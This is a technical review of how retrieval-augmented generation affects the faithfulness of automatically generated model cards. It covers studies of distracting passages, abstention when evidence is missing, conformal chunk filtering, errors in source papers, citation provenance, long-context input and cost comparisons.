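PaperQA3, the successor to PaperQA2, can read figures and tables. White, Braza and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing PaperQA3* that it improved accuracy by 15% to 45% on several parts of LABBench2. They also gave the system more control over its search and changed other components, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from reading figures and tables.

OpenScholar's extra steps, such as its feedback loop, also seem less necessary with newer generators. The Librarian study tested GLM-5, an open-weight model with about ten times as many parameters as Llama 70B, on OpenScholar's biomedical questions. With a single prompt and a BM25 search of OpenScholar's own collection, GLM-5 reached a citation F1 of 67.0, compared with 55.9 for OpenScholar's 70B version. Better passages still helped, as Librarian's evidence raised GLM-5's score to 73.8.

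### Retrieval or fine-tuning

Developers can also add knowledge to a model by fine-tuning it on examples. Prabha and colleagues compared this method with retrieval on their 150 questions for surgical patients. They fine-tuned one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 450 expert-written questions and answers, gave another passages from about 360 pages of patient guidance, and combined both methods in a third. An LLM judge rated hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and doctors checked whether each answer was correct. The last column excludes the 30 questions unrelated to surgery.

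| Version | Hallucination score | Correct answers to relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.3 | 85.0% |
| Retrieval | 1.4 | 91.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.3 | 90.8% |
| Both | 1.2 | 96.7% |

The drop from 2.3 to 1.4 or 1.3 comes from a test that was unfair to the unmodified model. The other three versions had instructions to refuse irrelevant questions, while the unmodified one received only the question. Its answers to the 30 irrelevant questions count towards the hallucination scores. If the judge gave all those answers the worst score and every refusal the best, the irrelevant questions would account for 0.8 points of the 0.9-point gap between the unmodified model and retrieval.

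The unmodified model's answers were also about five times as long as those produced with retrieval. The judge compared answers with fixed references, so it could count correct extra advice as unsupported if the reference didn't include it. On the relevant questions, only the combined version was significantly more accurate than the unmodified model.

The comparison between retrieval and fine-tuning is fairer, because both versions had refusal instructions. Their hallucination scores didn't differ significantly. The two methods seem to work about equally well for a stable subject where people keep asking similar questions.

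Model cards are a different task because each one covers a new model with its own datasets, settings and results. A generator fine-tuned on existing cards would learn how a card should read but not the facts for the next one. Fine-tuning for those facts would mean training again for every card, while retrieval only needs the new paper. This is an inference from how the two methods work, since Prabha and colleagues didn't test documents about new subjects.

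### What the successful cases have in common

The best-tested condition for more faithful text is that the generator receives the right passages. Removing OpenScholar's reranker cut citation F1 by 17 to 20 points, and replacing the retrieved passages with the correct section brought DeepSeek close to a perfect score. PaperQA2's accuracy also rose significantly when it considered ten chunks instead of one. In each case the researchers changed the evidence but not the generator, so we can be fairly confident that the evidence made the difference.

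The sources also have to state the answer. In most of these studies, the questions were written from the documents, which guaranteed that they did, so their results don't show what happens when the answer is missing. The Librarian study provides some evidence. Retrieval from papers didn't help GPT-5.4 with questions about the contents of biological databases (37.5% correct without it and 36.2% with it), although the two figures cover slightly different sets of questions. More direct evidence comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues, who found that models often answer even when the passage lacks the key fact. For a card, retrieval should therefore help much more with the training data than with ethical risks that the paper never discusses.

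Retrieval should also help most when the model doesn't already know the answer, though this has been only partly tested. In the guideline study, accuracy rose by 0.72 to 0.94 points for the three weaker models, but by only 0.36 for DeepSeek and 0.30 for GPT-5, and neither of these smaller gains was statistically significant. The radiology study found the same pattern, with little gain for the largest models. But on the 25 additional guideline questions, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as any of the weaker models. A model's gain seems to depend more on what it knows about the particular question than on its general strength. Retrieval also reduced hallucinations in all five models, including those that were already fairly accurate. For most cards about little-known models, the generator probably won't already know the answers, so retrieval should help.

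Retrieved passages make text more faithful only if the generator is good enough to use them. Asai and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave worse answers when given more than ten passages, while the version they had trained could handle 20. This was a direct test, but it used a small model from 2024, and current models can probably handle far more.

None of these studies tested how agreement between sources affects faithfulness. The guideline is a single document negotiated by 24 medical organisations, so it should contain few contradictions. A model's paper and its repository often describe different versions of the model, so retrieving from them will probably produce smaller gains.

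Recall is probably the biggest obstacle to repeating the guideline result with model cards. The guideline retriever reached 92% recall with five passages, while the older, smaller retrievers that Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested on machine-learning papers reached at most 53% with ten. Before trusting a card generator, developers can measure its retriever's recall by marking the relevant passages for a few dozen fields and counting how many the retriever finds.

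## When does retrieved evidence fail to help or do harm?

A retriever ranks chunks and returns a set number from the top, even when none of them contains the answer. In card generation, this happens for every field that the paper doesn't address.

### Passages that don't settle the question

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if at least one plausible answer to the question follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for determining which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage that says Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the set sufficient. Unlike an entailment check, this test doesn't need a proposed answer, so a system can run it before generating one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases.

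The 2024 models declined fewer questions when they were given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is good, because many of the passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases, which Joren and colleagues attribute mostly to memory and partly to lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers.

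A newer and larger test found that retrieval makes models better at declining to answer. For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 700 questions whose answers were in the Minecraft wiki as of March 2025. They wrote another 300 from pages created later, so the answers were not in the search index or, as far as they could tell, in the models' training data. The table shows averages for 27 models, 13 of which ran both with and without extended reasoning.

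| Retrieval | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The two studies are compatible because Joren and colleagues' rates cover all questions, while the rates here cover only questions the model should decline.

In the last row, multi-step retrieval added less than one point of accuracy and undid a quarter of the improvement in declining to answer. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Thakur and colleagues can't separate the effect of the new queries from that of having more text, but retrieving ten chunks instead of five also made models decline less often. *AdaQE-CG* is vulnerable to this problem because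 it keeps searching while a field is incomplete. An answer that appears only after several searches therefore needs a stricter check.

Models also made the subtler mistake of inferring that something was false because the retrieved text didn't mention it. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give 0 points. The retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, and the game's developers added copper later. If a paper doesn't mention a bias test, a card generator could make the same mistake by writing "the developers did not test for bias" instead of the correct entry, "not found".

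Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at declining to answer, although larger ones answered more accurately. Training models to decline works, but it also makes them decline questions they could answer. One 3-billion-parameter model trained this way declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many models wrote plausible answers without evidence, while a large Qwen3 reasoning model declined about 12% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer.

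The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to answer only from the reference material and to state which parts of the question that material doesn't cover. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this with three-part questions whose reference material covered only some of the parts. Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. The instruction cut these rates to 0% and 6%, but it also led Llama to withhold 7% of the answers it could have given. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person. In the test by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, the same Llama model over-answered far more often, so the instruction may not work as well everywhere.

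The additions that remained after the instruction were mostly overstatements, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". On a card, the same error would turn "mostly English text" into "English text". The rate of these additions depended on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 found them in 2% of its own covered answers, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17%.

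Joren and colleagues tested a remedy that works outside the generator. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2 to 10%. They didn't withhold every answer with insufficient passages, because that would discard many correct ones. For documentation, withholding them all is probably better, since a reader can't check a correct answer that has no source.

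A developer who adopts that rule needs an evaluator that does not penalise a generator for correctly leaving a field empty. The faithfulness measure from Ragas does, because it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. When Mohammadi scored 20 responses with it, all 20 lost points, including five that he had judged free of unsupported claims.

### Passages that resemble an answer

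Some irrelevant passages do much more damage than others. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measure this by giving a model a question and one irrelevant passage, with the instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

A passage is called a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. To test whether distractors matter when the answer is also available, a distractor was placed next to the correct passage. The table shows the share of general-knowledge questions answered correctly.

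| Model | Correct passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

Even the 70-billion-parameter model lost six points. All the models date from 2024, and current ones may be harder to distract.

The same passages tended to mislead different models. For example, when asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again", Falcon-3-3B gave the wrong film named in the distractor, even though the distractor explained that this answer was a popular misconception. Papers contain many similar passages, such as related-work sections that describe the training data of earlier models.

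A reranker makes the remaining distractors more misleading, because an irrelevant passage must look very relevant to rank highly. It can still help, because it also brings more relevant passages to the top. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that adding a reranker to BM25 search raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 51.2% to 59.3%. With embedding search, the gain was only 0.5 points when the passages stayed in ranked order.

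Amiraz and colleagues also trained models on hard distractors. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one question set from 40.3% to 49.4%, compared with 46.9% after training on ordinary search results. The advantage came entirely from questions where no passage contained the answer and the model had to recall it. When a relevant passage was present, training on ordinary results worked better (62.4% against 59.8%). Ordinary search results may therefore be the better training material for a card generator, which should leave a field empty when no passage answers it.

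### Filtering out doubtful chunks

Another approach is to remove doubtful chunks before the generator receives them. A retriever's scores don't indicate where to draw the line, so Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, set it by conformal prediction. This is a statistical method that uses past cases to choose a threshold with a known error rate:

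1. Take a few thousand questions whose source documents are known, and retrieve ten chunks for each.
2. Mark the chunks that come from the right document. For long documents, also require that the chunk's wording resemble the reference answer.
3. Rescale the retrieval scores to run from 0 to 1, and find the score that 90% of the correct chunks reach.
4. For new questions, keep only the chunks that reach that score.

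If the new chunks behave like the old ones, the filter has about a 90% chance of keeping a correct chunk. Geissler and colleagues also describe this as a 90% guarantee that a kept chunk comes from the right source, but the method doesn't provide that. For example, if the retriever returns 100 correct and 900 incorrect chunks, and the filter keeps 90 of the correct ones and 400 of the incorrect ones, it has kept 90% of the correct chunks, but only 18% of the chunks it kept are correct.

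The filter was tested with Llama 3 8B on 13 question sets, and an LLM judge scored the answers. The second column shows how often at least one chunk passed the filter, which should be about 90%.

| Question set | Questions with a kept chunk | Answer score, no filter | With filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0 | 59.5 | +6.5 |
| CUAD (contracts) | 94.8% | 51.6 | 57.1 | +5.5 |
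| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3 | 65.1 | −0.2 |
| eManual (device manuals) | 82.7% | 78.4 | 69.2 | −9.2 |
| FinQA (finance) | 75.8% | 59.7 | 49.5 | −10.2 |
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4% | 65.3 | 49.7 | −15.6 |

Of the 13 sets, five gained 4 to 6.5 points, five changed by less than 2, and three lost 9 to 16. The average change was −0.4 points.

The guarantee fails when the retriever ranks the correct chunk below the top ten, because the threshold is based only on correct chunks that ranked within it. On the finance questions, BM25 often missed the correct chunk. The filter then tended to discard everything, leaving the generator to answer without evidence. For a card, an empty result should lead to "not found", which would turn some of these losses into correct abstentions.

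Developers can also use the second column to decide whether to use the filter. All three sets below 85% lost accuracy, while no set above 89% lost more than 0.2 points. Developers can measure this share on a few hundred labelled fields before switching the filter on. They also have to set the threshold again after any change to the retriever. When Geissler and colleagues added a reranker, far more chunks passed the filter than the error rate implied.

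### A better retriever without better answers

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about AI policy from 947 laws, standards and guidelines. They separately trained its retriever on questions about these documents and its generator on pairs of answers that people had ranked.

The retriever improved on most measures. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 ÷ the position of the first relevant passage, rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and its recall at 5 rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The answers to 300 questions didn't improve:

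| Retriever | Generator | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mistral 7B | 0.581 |
| Original | Mistral 7B | 0.605 |
| Trained | Mistral 7B | 0.580 |
| Original | Mistral 7B, trained | 0.601 |
| Trained | Mistral 7B, trained | 0.559 |
| None | GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |

Mathur and colleagues give three reasons why retrieval failed. Some questions concerned recent policies that weren't in the collection, so the retriever returned older, related documents and the generator used them as evidence. Many countries use the same regulatory language, so the retriever sometimes returned another country's law. For questions with several conditions, such as a comparison that excludes certain authorities, it returned passages on the general topic that didn't meet all the conditions.

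The first reason also explains how the retrieval scores could rise without any benefit. The researchers measured the retriever on 50 queries, using passages that people had marked as relevant, so the test didn't cover queries for which the collection has no relevant passage. For those queries, a better retriever finds irrelevant passages that look more relevant, and these are more likely to mislead the generator. The researchers observed more confident hallucinations in some of these cases.

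The study is stronger evidence that the answers didn't improve than that they got worse. The score fell by 2.5 points with the untrained generator, which is within the margin of error. For a score near 0.6 on 300 questions, that margin is roughly five points either way if each answer is scored as right or wrong. The trained retriever was also worse on one measure, with recall at 20 falling from 0.59 to 0.48. If the generator needed several passages to answer a question, it may have received fewer of them.

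Training the generator raised its faithfulness score from 0.78 to 0.80, but not its accuracy. An answer can be faithful to its passage and still be wrong if the passage describes another country's law. Card generators face the same problem when a model has several releases, because the passages about each release are nearly identical. Labelling every chunk with the model and version it describes, and filtering on that label before ranking, should prevent more of these errors than a better similarity score.

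### Evidence that the model doesn't use

A generator can also receive the right passage and not use it. One possible cause is that the passage conflicts with the model's memory. Setiawan (2026) recounts in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* that Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages in 2021 and found that models tended to give the answer they had memorised. In 2024, Xie and colleagues showed that this happened largely because the swaps were crude, and that models readily followed a conflicting passage when it was coherent and convincing.

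Setiawan's own experiment supports this. He replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and put the passage among four others that didn't contain the answer. Three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters), instructed to abstain if the passages were insufficient, answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% gave the true answer. Models seem to use memory to fill gaps much more often than to override a clear passage, at least small ones, which have memorized less.

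Larger models may have more to lose from retrieval because they can already answer more questions correctly without it. The usual example is *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025), a study of antibiotics for dental patients at risk of endocarditis, an infection of the heart. It gave ten models passages from the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline and asked each model 28 true/false questions, five times each. An earlier study had tested three of these models without retrieval. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with and without retrieval, but with retrieval Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 62.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 69.3%.

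The researchers suggest that large models had already learned this well-known guideline in training, so the passages added little. They also note that the guideline's key facts, such as antibiotic regimens, are in tables, which the retriever may have handled badly. They didn't test either explanation.

Neither drop was statistically significant, and one question is worth 3.6 points. When the prompt began with "You are an experienced dentist", Gemini did slightly better with retrieval than without it. The scoring is also a problem because it counted answers that expressed uncertainty as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, which is worse than guessing, but it may often have declined to answer because the retrieved passages didn't settle the question, as a documentation system should. The study doesn't report how many answers were refusals or how often the retriever found the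 right passage.

In a letter to the journal, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) ask for full reporting of prompts, retrieval settings and model parameters, because readers otherwise can't separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up. They add that overall accuracy doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Denying antibiotics to a patient with an artificial heart valve is much worse than giving them to somebody who doesn't need them. On a model card, a wrong licence or a missing safety warning likewise matters more than a wrong number of layers.

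A passage's position in the prompt can also affect accuracy. Earlier research found that models make the most use of text near the beginning and end of a long input and tend to overlook facts in the middle. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this with the short lists of passages that retrieval systems normally use, moving one relevant passage through five positions among weak distractors. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 80.8% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last. Across the models they tested, position changed accuracy by at most about five percentage points.

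With real search results, the effect of passage position nearly disappeared. Placing the top five passages in ranked order, in reverse order or in either of two orders designed around each model's preferred positions did not work significantly better than random order. Hard distractors also rank near the top, so moving the top results into the positions the model uses most increases the influence of distractors as much as that of relevant passages. More than 60% of the questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results from embedding search, so removing distractors is likely to help more than reordering the list.

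### Errors in the source

A generator should follow the passage when the paper is correct, but when the paper is wrong, the generator copies the mistake into the card, and an evaluator that compares the card with the paper approves it. In Setiawan's experiment, the models repeated the planted error in their answers to about 26% of the edited questions, even though they could abstain. The same models answered at most 3% of the questions when the evidence was missing. Instructing the models to check whether the passages are sufficient can't expose a false passage, because it can still contain enough information to answer the question. Asking the models to reason step by step first made little difference.

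Setiawan also tried two checks that use the model's memory. In the first, the model answers the question again without any passages, and the system abstains if the model is confident and the two answers differ. This cut the answer rate on edited passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. The second uses an entailment model to compare the passages with the remembered answer. It kept more correct answers but failed when the model's memory contained the same error as the passage.

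Neither check would help much with a card for a little-known model. Both accept the retrieved passage when the generator's own knowledge is uncertain, and the generator has no knowledge of such a model. The passage has to be checked against another document, such as the configuration file, a later version of the paper or an independent evaluation.

Overstated claims are probably more common than plain errors, and they can grow as one paper cites another. In the endocarditis study, retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models, but neither drop was statistically significant. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that the benefit of retrieval is not universal, and describes retrieval as "actually reducing the accuracy of the other two" models without mentioning significance. A generator that retrieved only the later paper would repeat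 a stronger claim than the data support. A system should therefore retrieve the paper that reports an experiment rather than one that cites it, and include the sample size and uncertainty with the result.

A copy of a paper saved before its retraction contains no notice of it, so neither the retriever nor the generator can detect the retraction from the text. The system has to look up each paper's retraction status when it builds the index and again before it publishes a card.

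### Citations for sentences written from memory

A correct citation can still mislead readers about where a sentence came from. A generator may write that BERT was trained on BooksCorpus because it memorised the fact, then attach a chunk that happens to confirm it. Citation precision and recall are both perfect, since the sentence is true and the chunk supports it. In the next field, however, the model's memory may be wrong, and the citation will look just as convincing.

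Citation audits usually don't test for this, because they check only whether the source supports the statement. The experts who graded WikiCrow's articles and the jury that checked MCGenie's cards, for example, compared the text with the sources it cited. Such audits can also miss mild overstatement. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of answers by hand, without knowing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with one LLM judge on 20 and with a stronger one on 22. Most disagreements were about whether an answer went slightly beyond its source.

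Researchers can test where a sentence came from by changing the evidence and running the generator again. If they change the BooksCorpus word count in the chunk to 700 million and the card still gives 800 million, the number came from the model's memory. Setiawan edited passages in this way, but to study abstention rather than citations. Deleting the chunk is a weaker test, because if the sentence still appears, the model could have written it from memory but may still have used the chunk the first time.

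A third method looks inside the model. While a model writes, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, that affects how much the word contributes to the next one. Geissler and colleagues calculate a ratio for each of the K chunks:

lookback ratio = K × attention to the chunk ÷ (attention to all the context + attention to the text written so far)

Each attention value is an average per token. A low ratio suggests that the model was continuing its own text and making little use of the chunk. A small classifier trained on these ratios can reportedly detect inconsistent answers with a probability of up to 77%. However, it was trained to predict an LLM judge's verdict on the answer, not whether the chunk caused the sentence. The method also needs access to the model's internal values, which commercial services generally don't provide.

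For card generators, changing the evidence is the most practical of the three tests. A developer can alter one number or name in the source text for each of a sample of fields, regenerate those fields and count how many reflect the change. The sample should include well-known models like BERT, because a generator is most likely to write from memory about models that appeared often in its training data.

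## Is retrieval needed when a model can read the whole paper?

A card generator can also skip the retriever and give the language model the whole paper. Early versions of GPT-4 took at most 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of input (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, 2026), while GPT-5.5 takes up to 1.05 million. A paper of 7,000 to 10,000 words is roughly 9,000 to 13,000 tokens, about 1% of GPT-5.5's limit.

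When a model can read the whole paper, selecting chunks can only lose information, because everything the retriever returns is already in the paper. The loss can be large. The best set-up that Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested had a recall of only 53% within a single paper. Chunking also separates passages that explain each other. *LitMOF* (2025), which describes a system that corrects a database of porous crystals, uses whole papers for this reason. It reports more complete and consistent results than with retrieval, but illustrates this with one compound from one paper.

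Retrieval helps the generator focus on relevant passages. A whole paper contains many others that could distract it, and the right passage may be in the middle, where models tend to overlook it. A few chunks also use fewer tokens than a whole paper, and thousands of papers won't fit in any model's input. Retrieval also makes the output easier to check, since a reader can compare a sentence with a handful of passages.

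A system can also link values to their source passages without retrieval. TrialMind, the system described in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, splits a paper into numbered chunks and gives the model all of them. The model returns each value with the numbers of the chunks that support it. For a single paper, the main reasons to use retrieval are therefore focus and cost.

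### Direct comparisons

Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) make the most detailed comparison within single papers in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*. They used 2,257 articles from the social and behavioural sciences, averaging 18,268 tokens each. A language model received a finding from the abstract and had to extract the matching hypothesis from the body, then the statistical result that supports it. The table shows F1 averaged over four models.

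| Input | Hypothesis | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 5 retrieved paragraphs | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 20 retrieved paragraphs | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 5 paragraphs, specially trained retriever and reranker | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Only the correct paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

For hypotheses, every form of retrieval beat reading the whole paper. The difference was mostly in precision, which averaged about 0.38 with the whole paper and 0.54 with the best retriever, while recall rose only from 0.42 to 0.48. Models with the whole paper found nearly as many of the right sentences but returned more wrong ones, which supports the argument about focus.

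Statistical results were less clear-cut. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with the whole paper (0.35) than with the best retriever (0.30). Even the correct paragraph alone gave an average of only 0.52, so much of the difficulty lies in extracting the numbers rather than finding them. The researchers also removed all tables, where many papers report such numbers.

In a much smaller test, focusing on the relevant text also helped. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* had a language model answer questions about how clinical trials were reported and identify the supporting sentences. The model reached an F1 of 0.476 when it worked directly from the full text and 0.591 when it first picked out the relevant text. Both scores were markedly worse than those of the researchers' usual retriever, but the test covered only five pairs of articles and ten questions.

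Hamilton and colleagues found the opposite with equipment manuals. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano 162 safety questions about three machines, and supplied either passages from OpenAI's search service or all three manuals, about 248,000 tokens. With the full manuals, 73.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 65.4% with embedding search. Response times didn't differ significantly.

The two methods often failed on different questions. In 52 of the 324 paired answers, only the version with the full manuals was right, and in 27 only the version with retrieval was. So giving the model the full manuals didn't guarantee that it would use the right passage.

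Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Koneru and colleagues wanted one exact statement from a paper full of similar ones, so extra text made the results worse. Some of the safety questions required combining facts from different parts of a manual, and the answers suffered when a passage was missing. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), a survey, similarly favors long input when the evidence is spread evenly, and retrieval when it is sparse and the retriever is accurate. A model card needs both approaches, since the base model's name is a single fact, while a summary of limitations may draw on every experiment.

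The answer also depends on which generation of models is tested. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) notes that Llama 2 70B did as well with retrieval and 4,000 tokens as with the full document and 16,000. GPT-4, with a 32,000-token context, did better with full documents on several tests. Later work put retrieved chunks back in their original order and got better results than with full documents. None of the comparisons above used the strongest current models, which may be less affected by irrelevant text.

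### Was long input the limit in *MetaGAI*?

The best model in *MetaGAI*, Qwen3-30B-A3B, worked from the paper alone and left about a fifth of the reference fields on model cards empty. To test whether missing sources explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the GitHub and Hugging Face pages for 100 cards and compared the quality scores with those of the paper-only versions.

| Judge | Paper only | All sources | Change |
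|---|---|---|---|
| PhD student 1 | 4.358 | 4.376 | +0.018 |
| PhD student 2 | 3.456 | 3.435 | −0.021 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.770 | 3.946 | +0.176 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.304 | 4.226 | −0.078 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.061 | 2.726 | −0.335 |

Zhang and colleagues report a change of less than 0.02 "among reliable judges" and conclude that the model's ability to use long input, not its access to evidence, limited completeness. That figure roughly fits only the two students' scores, one of which changed by slightly more than 0.02. Scores from Llama-3.3-70B, the LLM judge that best matched the students on average, rose by 0.176.

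Access to evidence plausibly wasn't the main limit, because most of the reference fields on model cards came from the paper alone. But for the same reason, the extra sources couldn't have changed the scores much. The test also measured quality rather than completeness, so it doesn't show whether the model filled more fields.

The claim that long input is the problem is untested. Both versions contained the full paper, and the other two sources added little length, since the median README has fewer than 1,000 words. Researchers would have to shorten the input to show that its length matters. The model may instead have struggled to write many fields at once, or followed its instructions too cautiously.

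A better test would give the same model the whole paper, only the relevant chunks, or the whole paper with a question about one field at a time, and count the fields it fills in each case. If asking about one field at a time closed the gap between the whole paper and the chunks, long input would not be the cause.

### How much of the paper a model needs

*MOLE*'s developers had language models extract attributes such as size and licence from whole dataset papers, then from half and a quarter of each paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did about as well with the shortened papers as with the whole ones, so the developers infer that most of this information is near the beginning.

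Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse with less text. Part of that drop may be technical, because some models produced more errors with the shorter input, and the program substituted a random answer after six failed attempts.

For many attributes, a strong model doesn't need the whole paper. But cutting off the end would be a bad way to shorten a card generator's input, because papers often put their limitations and ethics statements there.

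Model size made little difference. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, got 60.3% of the attributes right and DeepSeek V3, with 685 billion, got 64.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best with 67.4%. All the models did poorly on links and licences, which are often missing from the paper. Every model improved when also given the page that hosts the dataset, Gemma by 1.62 percentage points. Extra sources did help here, perhaps because checking individual values can detect a small gain that a rating from 1 to 5 would miss.

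Size mattered more among very small models. For *MeXtract*, the same researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models on 1,889 papers that a larger model had annotated. They cut each input to fit an 8,192-token limit, with 2,048 tokens reserved for the answer, so the models missed the end of most papers.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| MeXtract, 0.5 billion parameters | 64.4 |
| MeXtract, 1.5 billion | 69.7 |
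| MeXtract, 3 billion | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.7 |
| Grok 4 | 81.5 |

Some of the gap between the 3-billion-parameter model and the large ones may come from the missing text. The developers also say that the smaller model generalises well to papers about AI models, which it wasn't trained on. But training raised its score on these papers, the task closest to writing model cards, by only 1.1 points, from 59.1 to 60.2.

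The form of the input can matter more than its length. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026) compared giving a model the PDF directly with giving it text and visual summaries extracted beforehand by software. Across 121 electrochemistry papers, the extracted input raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 from 0.57 to 0.97 at about a sixth of the cost, but GPT-4o's only from 0.55 to 0.64. *MOLE* found no consistent difference between LaTeX source, plain PDF text and a structured conversion, perhaps because its attributes mostly appear in ordinary sentences. When a model does badly with a whole PDF, developers should check how the PDF was converted before concluding that its length is the problem.

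### What it costs

Cost depends more on how many times the model reads the whole paper than on whether it does. Suppose a system answers CardGen's 31 questions about a 9,000-token paper using GPT-5.4 mini, at the prices Hamilton and colleagues list ($0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens). Each question with its instructions takes 100 tokens, and so does each answer. The retriever supplies 800 tokens of chunks per question, about as many as CardGen's retriever does.

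Providers can also cache the opening of a prompt, storing its processed form and charging less to reuse it. The example assumes cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Cost per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paper for every question | 31 | 282,100 | 22.6 cents |
| Retrieved chunks for every question | 31 | 27,900 | 3.5 cents |
| Whole paper for every question, cached | 31 | 282,100 (270,000 cached) | 4.3 cents |
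| Whole paper, one call per section of the card, cached | 7 | 66,100 (54,000 cached) | 2.7 cents |
| Whole paper, all questions in one call | 1 | 12,100 | 2.3 cents |

Without caching, retrieval cuts the cost by about 85%. With caching, the difference is less than a cent, and a single combined call is cheaper than retrieval. That is because the 31 sets of chunks add up to 24,800 tokens, nearly three times the length of the paper. One combined call uses fewer input tokens than retrieval if

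number of questions × retrieved tokens per question > tokens in the paper

which is true here from 12 questions upwards. The figure for retrieval also leaves out any extra calls for choosing sections or rewriting queries, which CardGen and *AdaQE-CG* both make.

A combined call may produce worse text. In the human ratings of *AdaQE-CG*, the cards that a model wrote in one pass ranked last. But Zhang and colleagues compared one call on the whole document with many calls on chunks, so the low ranking could be due to either the single call or the whole-document input. One call per section of the card is a sensible compromise, since the model writes only a few fields at a time and still has the whole paper. The most expensive method in the table costs 19 cents more than retrieval, which is trivial compared with the 40 minutes a person needs to write a card.

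Caching would also lower the best-known figure from Hamilton and colleagues' study of equipment manuals, where reading everything cost 26 times as much as retrieval. They counted the full price of all 248,000 tokens for every question, although the manuals came in the same order each time and could have been cached. With the discount assumed here, the ratio would be about three.

### One paper or thousands

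Reading the whole paper is a serious alternative to retrieval for a card about one model. It also works for large batches if each paper gets its own record. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) extracted data from 536 papers with one call per paper, for well under $10 per model.

A repository is harder to fit in a model's context window than a paper. Toma and colleagues had to summarise or remove files from 22 of their 48 repositories, mostly because of large vocabulary files. Choosing which files to include is a simple form of retrieval, and a person can write the rules for it in advance.

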